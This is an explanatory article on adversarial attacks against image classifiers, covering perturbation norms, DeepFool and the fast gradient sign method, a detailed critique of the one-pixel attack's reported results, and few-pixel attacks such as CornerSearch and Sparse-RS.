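# One-pixel attacks and universal perturbations on image classifiers

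## Images, classifiers and the size of a change

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "ship" or "frog". Since 2013 researchers have known that a very small change to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, can make an accurate classifier return a wrong label. They call the change a perturbation and the altered picture an adversarial example. One-pixel attacks and universal perturbations are two extreme ways of making such a change. A one-pixel attack recolours a single pixel of a given picture. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) reports that this worked on about two thirds of the images in one test set of small photographs. A universal perturbation is a single faint pattern that changes the label of most pictures it is added to. *Universal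 adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) reports patterns that did so for more than nine images in ten on some networks.

A one-pixel attack changes one pixel by a large amount and a universal perturbation changes the whole image slightly, so which change is smaller depends on how you measure it.

### Images as points

A computer stores each pixel of a colour image as three numbers, for the strength of red, green and blue. In the common 8-bit format each number runs from 0 to 255. The numbers for all the pixels, listed in order, form a vector, so an image is a point in a space with one dimension per number.

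Most of the experiments use two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). Each image takes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. ImageNet has over 15 million photographs in roughly 22,000 categories, but researchers mostly use the part that belongs to an annual contest, which has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images. The contest began in 2010, as Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues recount in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). ImageNet photographs vary in size, but networks need inputs of a fixed size. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012)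 fed their network, now known as AlexNet, patches of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers per image.

A classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. Many networks also pass the scores through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1 without changing their order. Every point in the space of images gets a label, so the classifier divides the space into regions, each with a single label. The decision boundary is the set of points where the label changes. For an image whose correct class is known, the margin is the score of that class minus the highest score of any other class. The margin is positive when the classifier is right, zero on the boundary and negative when the classifier is wrong.

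An attacker adds a perturbation r to an image x to try to get x + r across the boundary. The result must still be an image, with every value between 0 and 255. Attack programs therefore clip values that fall outside this range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains.

### Three measures of a perturbation

If r has entries r₁, …, rₙ, its ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, √(r₁² + … + rₙ²). Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, the maximum of |r₁|, …, |rₙ|. Its ℓ0 norm is the number of nonzero entries. This is not strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation doesn't change the count. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count changed pixels instead of entries, so a pixel counts once however many of its three colour values change. By this count, a one-pixel attack has an ℓ0 norm of 1.

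These measures can give opposite rankings for the same two changes, for example turning a single black pixel white and changing every value in the image by 10.

| Change, on the 0–255 scale | ℓ0 (pixels) | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, full range in all three colours | 1 | 442 | 255 |
| Every value by 10, CIFAR-10 image | 1,024 | 554 | 10 |
| Every value by 10, 224 × 224 ImageNet image | 50,176 | 3,880 | 10 |

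The ℓ2 lengths follow from the definition: √3 × 255 ≈ 442, √3,072 × 10 ≈ 554 and √150,528 × 10 ≈ 3,880. The single-pixel change is by far the largest in the table by ℓ∞ but the smallest by ℓ0 and ℓ2. Its length of 442 is also the maximum for one pixel, and a mid-grey pixel can change by only about 222 before it reaches white or black.

Changing every value in an image by ε has the same Euclidean length as turning one pixel from black to white when ε equals 255 divided by the square root of the number of pixels. That is about 8 levels on CIFAR-10 and only 1.1 levels on a 224 × 224 image. So on a large image, a very small change to every value is as long as the largest possible change to one pixel. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the average ℓ2 norm of an ImageNet validation image as about 50,000, and the length of the single-pixel change is less than 1% of that.

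The shape of the set of images an attacker can search also depends on which norm is limited. A limit on ℓ2 gives a ball around the original image, and a limit on ℓ∞ gives a box. For a one-pixel attack on a CIFAR-10 image, the set consists of 1,024 three-dimensional slices, one for each pixel, each spanning the full colour range. Su and colleagues stress that earlier attacks could usually change every pixel but limited the total strength of the change, while theirs limits the number of pixels but not the strength.

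None of these norms is a reliable guide to what a person will notice. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance metric is a perfect measure of human perception, and they leave the search for a better one to later work. The units are also easy to misread, because many papers scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so a change of 10 levels appears as 0.039.

### The distance to a boundary

How far must an image move before its label changes? For a linear classifier with two classes there is an exact answer. Let the classifier compute f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b a constant, and let the sign of f(x) decide the label. The boundary is the flat surface on which f is zero. A perturbation r reaches it when w·r = −f(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality |w·r| can never exceed ‖w‖‖r‖, with both lengths in the ℓ2 norm, so r must have length at least

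|w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

The perturbation attains this minimum when it runs parallel to w, which gives r = −f(x)w/‖w‖².

A two-dimensional example can serve as a check. If w = (3, 4), b = −20 and x = (2, 1), then f(x) = −10 and ‖w‖ = 5, so the boundary lies at distance 2. The perturbation is (1.2, 1.6), and f is zero at (3.2, 2.6). The smallest perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. To keep the largest single change as small as possible, one moves every entry by |f(x)| divided by the sum of the absolute weights, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Here each entry moves by 10/7, or about 1.43.

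With more than two classes, the boundary between the current label and a rival is the surface where their scores are equal. The same formula gives the distance to this boundary as the gap between the two scores divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. The nearest boundary may belong to a class that scores below the runner-up, if that class's score gains faster on the leader's as the image changes. The margin alone therefore does not determine the distance.

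Neural networks are not linear, and their class regions have curved or creased edges. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) therefore repeats the linear step. Its algorithm, also called DeepFool, replaces each class score with its tangent at the current image, which is a linear function. It uses this approximation to calculate the distance to every rival class, moves the image to the nearest boundary, and checks the real network's label. If the label has not changed, the algorithm repeats the process from the new point. The steps can end on the boundary, so in their experiments the researchers multiplied the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the image across.

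In practice, fewer than three rounds were usually enough. However, the method is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the shortest perturbation, so the length it returns is only an upper bound on the true distance to the boundary. Showing that no shorter perturbation exists requires a proof, called a certificate. Carlini and Wagner describe that approach as sound but much harder in practice.

### Kinds of attack, and how to score them

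An attack is targeted if the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. Targeted attacks are harder. DeepFool moves an image towards the nearest decision boundary, so it works only as an untargeted attack, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes. In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, Su and colleagues ran targeted attacks towards each of the nine wrong classes and counted an untargeted success if at least one of them worked.

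In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients, which show how to change the image to raise or lower each score fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the outputs. A full list of probabilities reveals much more than a label alone. "One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks" calls its method "semi-black-box" because it needs these probabilities.

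An attacker without access to the weights can still use gradients, because a perturbation computed on one network tends to fool another, a property called transfer. The attacker trains a substitute model, attacks it with full access, and submits the resulting images to the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) examined transfer between quite different kinds of learning system and included black-box attacks on commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. According to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), untargeted examples that transfer are easy to find, but targeted ones rarely keep their intended label on the second model.

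Papers on these attacks report their results in three percentages. The success rate is the share of attacked images for which the attack finds a label-changing perturbation. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes when one universal perturbation is added, whether or not the original prediction was correct. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly both before and after the attack.

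Suppose a network labels 800 of 1,000 test images correctly. One attacker targets those 800 and causes the network to mislabel 400, for a success rate of 50% and a robust accuracy of 40%. Another attacker adds a universal perturbation to all 1,000 images and changes 500 labels, 150 of which were already wrong. The fooling rate is also 50%, but 450 images remain correct, so robust accuracy is 45%. The first attacker also searched for a separate change to each image, while the second used a single pattern for all of them. Success rates, fooling rates and robust accuracies therefore cannot be compared directly with one another. Even robust accuracy holds only for the attack and size limit used to measure it, and a weak attack will make any network appear more robust than it is.

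### From blind spots to linearity

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method, to approximate the perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 norm that would produce a chosen wrong label. For every image they tried, on every network, they found a perturbation that was hard to see. In one demonstration, AlexNet labelled a whole row of altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 such examples was 0.0065 on the 0–1 scale, or between one and two levels out of 255.

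Random noise was far less effective. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a classifier was still right about half the time when noise made the digits hardly readable, while perturbations about sixteen times weaker reduced its accuracy to zero. The perturbations could also fool a network they were not made for. The researchers split the MNIST training images into halves and trained a network on each. Perturbations just large enough to fool the first network gave the second an error rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for noise of similar size, so very little of the effect transferred at minimal size. When they enlarged the same perturbations by about 40% on average, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, while the rate for noise stayed below 3%.

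Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of very low probability, but so densely that nearly every image has one close by, much as every real number has a rational number close by. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found this hard to reconcile with the transfer of adversarial examples between networks, because it doesn't explain why networks that differ in design and training data would have pockets in the same places.

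"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" proposed that networks are vulnerable to small perturbations because they are too linear. If a linear score w·x has n input values and weights of average magnitude m, changing every value by ε in the direction that raises the score increases it by εmn. The perturbation's ℓ∞ norm stays at ε however large the image is, but its effect grows in proportion to n. With the same ε and m, a 224 × 224 image allows 49 times the effect that a CIFAR-10 image does. Noise of the same size with random signs changes the score much less, because most of its contributions cancel.

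Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that their builders choose nearly linear components because these make networks easier to train. If so, a single linear step should be enough to fool them. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the image and moves every value by ε in the direction of that gradient's sign. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, it raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. A change of a quarter of the full range is large, but the researchers defend it because MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or blank, and people can easily read the altered digits.

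On the linear account, adversarial examples also transfer between networks because networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights, and so are vulnerable to perturbations in the same directions. The account also implies that a perturbation's direction matters more than the starting image. Two years before anyone computed a universal perturbation, Goodfellow and colleagues inferred from this that perturbations should carry over from one clean image to another.

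DeepFool then measured small perturbations more precisely. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found perturbations that averaged 0.19% and 0.27% of the image's length on two ImageNet networks, and 2.3% on a CIFAR-10 network, where the fast gradient sign method needed about five times as much. Part of this gap arises because the comparison used the ℓ2 norm, while the sign method aims at a small ℓ∞ norm. The factor fell to about three when the researchers measured both methods by ℓ∞. For an ImageNet photograph of average length, 0.19% to 0.27% is very roughly 100 to 135 units, well under the 442 that one pixel can contribute. A one-pixel attack on such an image can therefore be long enough, but it is difficult because it can move the image in so few directions.

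The linear explanation gained early acceptance but was still being tested years later. Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2016 that the hypothesis "appears to be true". *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it directly. Many common networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they consist of flat pieces joined at creases, and the test located every crease along a straight line between an image and its fast-gradient-sign counterpart. The strict form of the hypothesis requires both images to lie on the same flat piece. They did not, and the line between them crossed significantly more creases than lines in random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the hypothesis. That seems right for the strict version but too strong for a looser one, since a function can have many shallow creases and still rise at a nearly steady rate. *Adversarial Examples in Random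 Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) still says that approximate linearity matches the observations qualitatively, including how easily simple algorithms find adversarial examples. DeepFool's speed also suggests approximate linearity, since it would need one step on an exactly linear classifier and usually needed fewer than three on the networks tested.

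## The one-pixel attack

Gradient-based attacks such as the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool rely on the effect of very small changes, but a single pixel usually has to change by a large part of its range before the label changes. Su and colleagues instead use a search that doesn't need gradients. Among all images that differ from the original in one pixel, they look for the one to which the network gives the highest probability for a chosen wrong class. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and each can take 256³ colours, so there are about 17 billion candidates.

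The search uses only output probabilities, so it also works on networks that have no gradients. Su and colleagues knew of one earlier use of a single pixel to change a label. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan had used it as a first step towards an attack on about 30 pixels and had not measured how often one pixel was enough.

### How the search works

Su and colleagues use differential evolution, a general-purpose optimisation method that Storn and Price published in 1997. It keeps a population of candidate solutions and makes new ones by adding the difference between two candidates to a third.

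In the one-pixel attack, a candidate is five numbers (x, y, R, G, B) that give a pixel's position and its new red, green and blue values. The program starts with 400 candidates. It draws their positions uniformly at random from the image and their colour values from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127. Nearly a third of these colour values fall below 0 or above 255. If the program clips them to the valid range, many candidates start with at least one colour value of 0 or 255.

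In each generation the program makes 400 new candidates, called children, one for each existing candidate, or parent. To make a child, it picks three candidates r1, r2 and r3 at random and computes

x_r1 + 0.5 (x_r2 − x_r3).

Here is one update with made-up numbers:

| | x | y | R | G | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_r1 | 12 | 20 | 200 | 40 | 90 |
| x_r2 | 18 | 9 | 250 | 10 | 130 |
| x_r3 | 8 | 15 | 130 | 60 | 30 |
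| 0.5 (x_r2 − x_r3) | 5 | −3 | 60 | −25 | 50 |
| Child | 17 | 17 | 260 | 15 | 140 |

Clipping reduces the red value of 260 to 255. The child then represents the original image with pixel (17, 17) recoloured to (255, 15, 140), a strong pink. The program runs the network on this image and uses the probability of the target class as the child's fitness. The child replaces its parent if its fitness is higher, for example 0.12 against 0.07. Otherwise the parent stays.

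Differences between candidates are large while the population is spread over the image and shrink as it gathers around a few good pixels, so the steps become finer automatically. Most forms of differential evolution also use crossover, which copies some of the parent's numbers into the child. Su and colleagues left it out, so a child normally shares no numbers with the parent it may replace. Each child can replace only one parent, so a single good candidate cannot quickly take over the population.

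Earlier versions of the paper, including the one Su and colleagues posted in February 2018, print the formula with a plus sign between x_r2 and x_r3. With a plus sign, the child above would be (25, 32, 390, 75, 170). Each entry in a child would on average be twice the population's mean for that entry, so the search would soon leave the image. The latest version has a minus sign, and the plus was presumably a misprint.

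The search runs for at most 100 generations, or 40,000 children. The rule for stopping earlier differs between experiments. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the search stops when the probability of the target class passes 90%. In a later experiment on the original CIFAR-10 test images, it stops as soon as the target class overtakes the original one. On ImageNet, the attack is untargeted. The fitness is the probability of the true class, which the search minimizes, and the search stops when this drops below 5%. The program then checks whether another class has a higher probability.

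Su and colleagues plotted this fitness over time for some of the images they had attacked successfully. It fell smoothly for some images and dropped abruptly between generations for others, as one would expect when a child happens to land on a much more sensitive pixel.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 experiments used three convolutional networks (AllConv, Network in Network and VGG16), which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Their accuracy on unaltered test data ranged from 83.3% to 87.2%.

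For the main experiment, Su and colleagues drew 500 images per network from a version of the test set distributed by Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. This version has 300,000 images instead of the original 10,000. They preferred it because images in practice also contain unknown noise. They inspected the set visually and found duplicated, rotated, clipped and blurred images, and some with a few random bad pixels. Nobody has published the procedure that produced these images. The untargeted success rates on this set come from nine targeted searches per image.

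They then repeated the attack on the original test set, using only images that the networks classified correctly. The success rates were far lower:

| Network | Kaggle images | Original test images | Random pixels, Kaggle images | Average evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 68.7% | 22.6% | 49.7% | 16,000 |
| Network in Network | 71.7% | 35.2% | 41.7% | 12,400 |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 31.4% | 15.6% | 20,000 |

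An evaluation is one query to the network. For the original test images, the table gives results from a separate untargeted search. Untargeted success rates derived from targeted searches on 300 of these images were similar, between 22.7% and 32.0%.

The success rate of targeted attacks, which try to reach a particular wrong class, fell even more steeply, from 16% to 23% on the Kaggle images to 3.4% to 5.6% on the original ones. One pixel could move the average Kaggle image to between 1.5 and 2.1 other classes, compared with between 0.3 and 0.5 for the average original image. The most resistant network also changed, from VGG16 on the Kaggle images to AllConv on the original ones.

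Successful attacks on the three CIFAR-10 networks changed the pixel substantially, altering each of its colour values by 123 to 145 levels on average, or about half of the full range.

### Why the headline overstates the attack

The 67.97% success rate for CIFAR-10 in the paper's abstract is the unweighted average of the three rates on Kaggle images. The same average on the original test set is 29.7%.

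Part of the gap comes from how Su and colleagues defined success. In the Kaggle experiment, they kept images that the network had already misclassified and used the network's own prediction as the true label, so a pixel that corrected a mistake counted as a successful attack. The 67.97% figure is therefore closer to a fooling rate than to a success rate on correctly classified images.

If the networks were about as accurate on the Kaggle images as on ordinary ones, they would have misclassified 13% to 17% of them before any attack, which is too few to explain the whole gap. Even if one pixel changed the label of all of these images, and changed the labels of the others as often as on the original test set, the three rates would be only about 34% to 44%. The alterations to the Kaggle images must account for much of the rest, by causing more mistakes or making the networks less confident. Su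 and colleagues also suggest that the original images were probably harder to attack because the networks classified them more accurately and confidently. However, they had retrained the networks, with small changes to two of them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the images.

The attack therefore succeeded on between about a fifth and a third of ordinary photographs of this size. Multiplying the share of images on which it failed by each network's accuracy gives a robust accuracy of roughly 56% to 66%. That is a serious loss from changing one pixel in 1,024, but it does not support the paper's remark that one pixel is enough for most natural images. The paper makes this remark when comparing the one-pixel attack, which succeeded on 35.2% and 31.4% of images, with the fast gradient sign method, which can change every pixel and succeeded on more than 90%.

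The headline also changed as the paper went through several versions before and after its publication in a journal in 2019:

| Version | CIFAR-10 images | Networks | CIFAR-10 headline | ImageNet headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (2017) | 1,000 | 1 | 73.8% | none |
| February 2018 | 500 per network | 3 | 68.36% | 41.22% of 600 images |
| Latest | 500 per network | 3 | 67.97% | 16.04% of 105 images |

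In the first version of their paper, Su and colleagues attacked a single network similar to AllConv and ran the search for up to 75 generations, or until confidence in the target class reached 99%. Because of this stopping rule, the first version reports an average confidence above 98% in the wrong label, compared with 74% in the latest version. The small drop from 68.36% to 67.97% comes entirely from a lower figure for Network in Network.

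A change in the description of the experiment matters more. In the February 2018 version, Su and colleagues wrote that the 500 images came from "the cifar-10 test dataset", so readers would have taken these for results on the standard benchmark. The latest version gives exactly the same rates for AllConv and VGG16 but describes the images as coming from Kaggle's altered set. The stated stopping rule also changed, from 50% to 90% probability for the target class, while AllConv's average confidence stayed at 79.40%, and the two descriptions can't both be right for the same run.

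### One AlexNet and about a hundred photographs

The ImageNet experiment was much smaller. Su and colleagues attacked one network, a public copy of AlexNet with an accuracy of 57.3%, on 105 randomly chosen test images resized to 227 by 227 pixels. Changing one pixel changed the network's label for 16.04% of them.

The sample size is also uncertain. Su and colleagues reported 16.04% for 105 images, but an earlier version of their paper gave the same figure for 150. Neither sample size can produce exactly that percentage, though 17 out of 106 would. With a sample of about 106 images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 10% to 24% because of chance variation.

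The fall from 41.22% in February 2018 is harder to interpret. The network and its accuracy stayed the same, but the images came from the test set instead of the validation set, and the later version adds details of how Su and colleagues converted and resized them. They warn that such preprocessing can affect both the network's accuracy and the attack's success, but they tested only one method. They also say they followed the CIFAR-10 procedure. If this means they again kept misclassified images, the rate includes many photographs that AlexNet had already got wrong.

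After a successful attack, the winning label's probability averaged only 22.91%. Su and colleagues interpret this as an almost even spread over the remaining classes, but an even spread over 1,000 classes would give each one 0.1%, so the description does not fit. The figure was 5.5% in February 2018, which fits somewhat better. Su and colleagues also note that their fitness function only lowers the true class's probability and does not try to raise that of any particular wrong class, which would keep the winning label's probability low.

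The experiment may still underestimate how many large photographs have a vulnerable pixel. A 227 × 227 image has about 50 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, but Su and colleagues kept the same population and number of generations because of limited time. The search can also miss a working pixel on a small image, so all the success rates are lower bounds on the share of images whose classification a single pixel could change.

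### Which labels change most easily

Changing one pixel made the classifier label cats as dogs far more often than as automobiles, and dogs and cats were also easy to turn into each other on the original test set. For most pairs of classes, the attack worked about equally often in both directions, as one would expect if images of both classes lie about equally close to the boundary between them.

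The attack did not always work equally well in both directions between classes. On the original images, it often turned ships into airplanes but rarely airplanes into ships. On the Kaggle images with Network in Network, it easily moved ships into other classes but rarely moved other images into the ship class. For AllConv, the deer class was unbalanced. Su and colleagues suggested that a class whose region is long and thin, with its images close to the edge, would be easy to leave and hard to enter. Because the unbalanced classes differed between networks in the Kaggle experiment, they doubted that an attacker could make much use of them.

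A few images could be moved to almost any wrong class by changing one pixel. For one photograph of a dog, the search found single-pixel changes that made AllConv assign a probability near 100% to each of the nine wrong classes in turn.

### Does differential evolution help?

Su and colleagues compared the evolutionary search with random guessing on the Kaggle images. Each guess changed a random pixel to a random colour. Random guessing succeeded on 49.7% of images for AllConv, 41.7% for Network in Network and 15.6% for VGG16.

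How much these figures show depends on how many guesses the random search made, but the paper gives both 100 attempts per image and 80,000 evaluations for each method. The second number doesn't fit differential evolution either, since 100 generations of 400 children require 40,000 evaluations.

With 80,000 guesses, the random search would try about 78 colours on every pixel, so it would be odd for it to fail on 84% of the images for VGG16 when differential evolution succeeded on 64%. A hundred guesses seems more likely. In that case, vulnerable pixels are common in the Kaggle images, because a 50% chance of success in 100 guesses requires about one guess in 145 to work. But the comparison would then be weak evidence about the benefit of evolution, because the starting population contains 400 random candidates, four times as many as the random search would have tried in total.

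A better comparison is a systematic sweep, in which an attacker tries every pixel in each of the eight colours whose red, green and blue values are each 0 or 255. For a CIFAR-10 image this takes 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 evaluations, while differential evolution averaged between 12,400 and 20,000. The sweep also tests all nine wrong classes at once, because each evaluation returns the probabilities of all ten classes, whereas Su and colleagues ran a separate search for each target class.

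On large images, however, differential evolution needs fewer evaluations than a sweep. A 227 × 227 image has 51,529 pixels, so a sweep takes about 412,000 evaluations, sixteen times the 25,600 that differential evolution averaged on AlexNet. But differential evolution seldom succeeded on images this large.

A sweep over extreme colours can miss attacks. It would miss none if the scores were linear in a pixel's three colour values, because a linear function on a cube takes its highest and lowest values at the corners, which are the extreme colours. Real networks are nonlinear, so a pixel may change the label when it is medium orange but not when it is red or yellow. A failed sweep therefore does not prove that the image is safe. Testing every possible colour of every pixel would show whether it is, but would take about 17 billion evaluations per image. The sweep also finds only colours at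 the limits of the range, which often stand out more than a subtler colour that would have worked.

### Later searches and the quality of the evidence

*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) surveys 32 studies published between 2017 and 2026. Differential evolution remains the most common method, and much of the later work focuses on making it more efficient.

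In 2023, Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen introduced OPPSLA, which uses program synthesis, the automatic construction of a computer program to meet a stated goal. OPPSLA searches for a program that generates the attack, rather than searching directly for a pixel. It uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which repeatedly alters the program at random and sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. Morshed and colleagues report that OPPSLA needed about a third of the queries that differential evolution did, and that its programs carried over from one network to another. They also see a risk that the programs fit too closely to the set of conditions from which OPPSLA builds them.

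Other methods are faster but less general. RISOPA combines evolutionary search with gradient information and ran up to 57 times faster than differential evolution, but it needs partial access to the network. An attack on facial-expression classifiers halved the computing time by searching within patches of similar neighbouring pixels, though it failed outside the critical parts of the face. For high-resolution images, OPA4HR estimates gradients from the outputs and cut the number of queries by about half.

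These gains come from different images, networks and stopping rules, and Morshed and colleagues warn against using them to rank the methods. Their own paper shows how easily a comparison can go wrong. The main text reports an 83% success rate on CIFAR-10 for an attack called CriPI, but only a table shows that CriPI changed five pixels to reach that rate.

Morshed and colleagues rated most of the 32 studies 4 or 5 out of 5 for quality, which seems generous. They classed 28 as reproducible but found full code repositories for only two. They considered the data highly diverse in only four studies, and most studies relied on small images such as those in MNIST and CIFAR-10. None measured whether vision transformers, newer networks that process an image as a set of patches, resist one-pixel changes better than convolutional networks do.

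One weakness of the review is that it does not explain where most of its duplicates came from. It started from 3,929 records and discarded 3,647 as duplicates. Google Scholar supplied 3,113 of the records and the other two databases supplied 816 together, so overlap between the databases can explain at most 816 duplicates.

Several of the studies concern medical images. One group of experiments attacked an IBM breast-cancer classifier that looks for dividing cells in small patches of tissue images. In one table, Morshed and colleagues list a 91% success rate for turning "mitosis" (a dividing cell) into "normal", but in another they use the same figure for lowering the classifier's confidence in cancer, from 0.96 to 0.10 in the example given. Changing "normal" to "mitosis" was harder. The attacking pixel was most often yellow, white or black, and a sweep over extreme colours would test all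 three.

Another study used differential evolution to attack small medical images of skin lesions and tissue, which took less than two minutes per image. It found greyscale images more robust than colour ones. A third paper on medical imaging offers a conceptual framework but no measurements. The evidence that one pixel can alter an automated diagnosis therefore comes from a few classifiers, often working on reduced images or small patches, where each pixel is a larger share of the image than in a full-size scan.

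In nearly all of this work, the attacker edits the stored image and feeds it directly to the network. Morshed and colleagues doubt that one-pixel attacks are much of a threat when a camera takes the picture, because sensor noise, changing light and compression can disturb a single pixel. They cite one physical test, on traffic signs, in which the attack worked a quarter of the time at viewing angles of up to 45 degrees.

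## Attacks that change a few pixels

When one pixel is not enough to change a label, an attacker can change several. A few-pixel attack may change at most k pixels, each to any colour, and k is its pixel budget. The number of possibilities grows very fast with k. For the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, the number of ways to pick five is

(1,024 × 1,023 × 1,022 × 1,021 × 1,020) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 9.3 × 10¹².

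A computer that classified 10,000 images a second would need about 29 years to try each of these five-pixel sets once, with a single colour per pixel. Trying eight extreme colours for every pixel would take 8⁵ = 32,768 times as long. There are about 5 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20 pixels in an image of the same size, and more than 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 50 pixels in a 224 × 224 image.

In a real network, the effect of changing one pixel depends on the others, so an attacker who tests each pixel alone and changes the best k together may not find the strongest attack. Gradients also help less than they do for faint perturbations, because gradient methods work best when the allowed perturbations form a convex set, one that contains the average of any two of its members. The ℓ2 ball and the ℓ∞ box are convex, but the set of perturbations that change at most five pixels is not. The average of two such perturbations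 can change ten pixels, so a gradient step tends to leave the allowed set. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) add in *σ-zero* that finding the smallest number of changes is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case quickly.

All the attacks below therefore look for a good but not necessarily optimal choice of which pixels to change and which colours to give them. Choosing the colours is easier. Once an attack has fixed the pixels, each colour value can vary freely between 0 and 255, so the allowed set is a box again and ordinary gradient steps work. Many attacks skip the gradient steps and try only the eight extreme colours.

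Some attacks count changed colour values instead of changed pixels. Each pixel in an RGB image has three colour values, so a budget of 50 values is stricter than a budget of 50 pixels, which allows up to 150 values to change.

### Early attacks

In 2016 Papernot and colleagues published the Jacobian saliency map attack. It computes how strongly each input value affects the class scores, ranks the values by how much changing them would shift the scores toward a chosen wrong class, and changes the highest-ranked ones. The 30-pixel attack of Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan used a greedy local search instead of gradients. It improved a perturbation through small changes, using only the network's outputs to evaluate them.

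Like DeepFool, SparseFool approximates the decision boundary as flat, but it looks for a perturbation with a small ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, 2025). On a linear classifier, minimising this norm favours changing few entries. In the earlier two-dimensional example, with w = (3, 4) and f(x) = −10, the perturbation with the smallest Euclidean length changed both entries. The one with the smallest ℓ1 norm changes only the second, which has the larger weight, by 10/4 = 2.5. In an image, a value soon reaches 0 or 255, and the attack must then change the next one. SparseFool has no fixed limit on the number of pixels it changes, so it does poorly in tests that set one.

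Croce and Hein introduced two attacks in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019). CornerSearch begins with the sweep described in the previous section, which tries all eight extreme colours at every pixel. It then ranks the changes and tests combinations of the best ones. On a 224 × 224 image, the sweep alone takes 401,408 queries. The other attack, PGD₀, is a version of projected gradient descent. After each gradient step, it returns the image to the allowed set by keeping the k pixels that have changed most and restoring the rest. PGD₀ is much faster than CornerSearch but easily gets stuck, because a new pixel can enter the selection only by changing more than one of the current k.

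The strength of PGD₀ also depends heavily on its settings. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) tuned its step size and ran it for 2,000 steps. With a budget of 50 pixels, it reduced the robust accuracy of an ImageNet ResNet-50 to 18.8%. A 2026 preprint ran it as 100 restarts of 100 steps and reported 48.2% for a network of the same design. The networks' weights and the test images may have differed, but another attack gave similar results in both papers, so the settings probably explain most of the gap.

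### Random swaps

Croce and colleagues' Sparse-RS attack searches at random, without using gradients or a ranking of pixels. It starts by picking k pixels at random and giving each a random extreme colour. At every step it restores some of these pixels to their original colours, recolours the same number of new, randomly chosen pixels in the same way, and runs the network once. It keeps the swap if the margin has fallen and otherwise undoes it. The attack succeeds when the margin becomes negative.

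The number of pixels in a swap shrinks during the search. With k = 50 and a limit of 10,000 queries, the published schedule gives swaps of about eight pixels at first, four after 50 queries, and one from query 4,000 on. Large swaps find a promising region quickly, but once most of the changed pixels are useful, a large swap would usually remove more useful pixels than it added.

Croce and colleagues tested Sparse-RS on two ordinarily trained ImageNet networks, using images that the networks classified correctly:

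| Network | Pixel budget | Success rate | Median queries | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 50 | 97.6% | 88 | 737 |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 94.6% | 150 | 1,176 |
| VGG-16 | 150 | 100% | 25 | 171 |
| ResNet-50 | 150 | 100% | 49 | 359 |

Half of the images took no more than 150 queries, even with the smaller budget. The means are much higher because, for a few images, the attack took thousands of queries or reached the limit without succeeding. A targeted attack with 150 pixels also succeeded on 98.2% and 95.6% of images, but the median query counts were 4,914 and 6,960.

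When allowed to change 50 pixels, Sparse-RS reduced robust accuracy to 1.8% on the VGG network and 4.2% on the ResNet. CornerSearch reduced it to 18% and 28% on a sample of 100 images, although it had 600,000 queries and Sparse-RS had 10,000. Sparse-RS also beat the white-box attacks in the comparison, including PGD₀. When Croce and colleagues limited Sparse-RS to 50 colour values instead of 50 pixels, robust accuracy rose to 7.2% and 11.2%.

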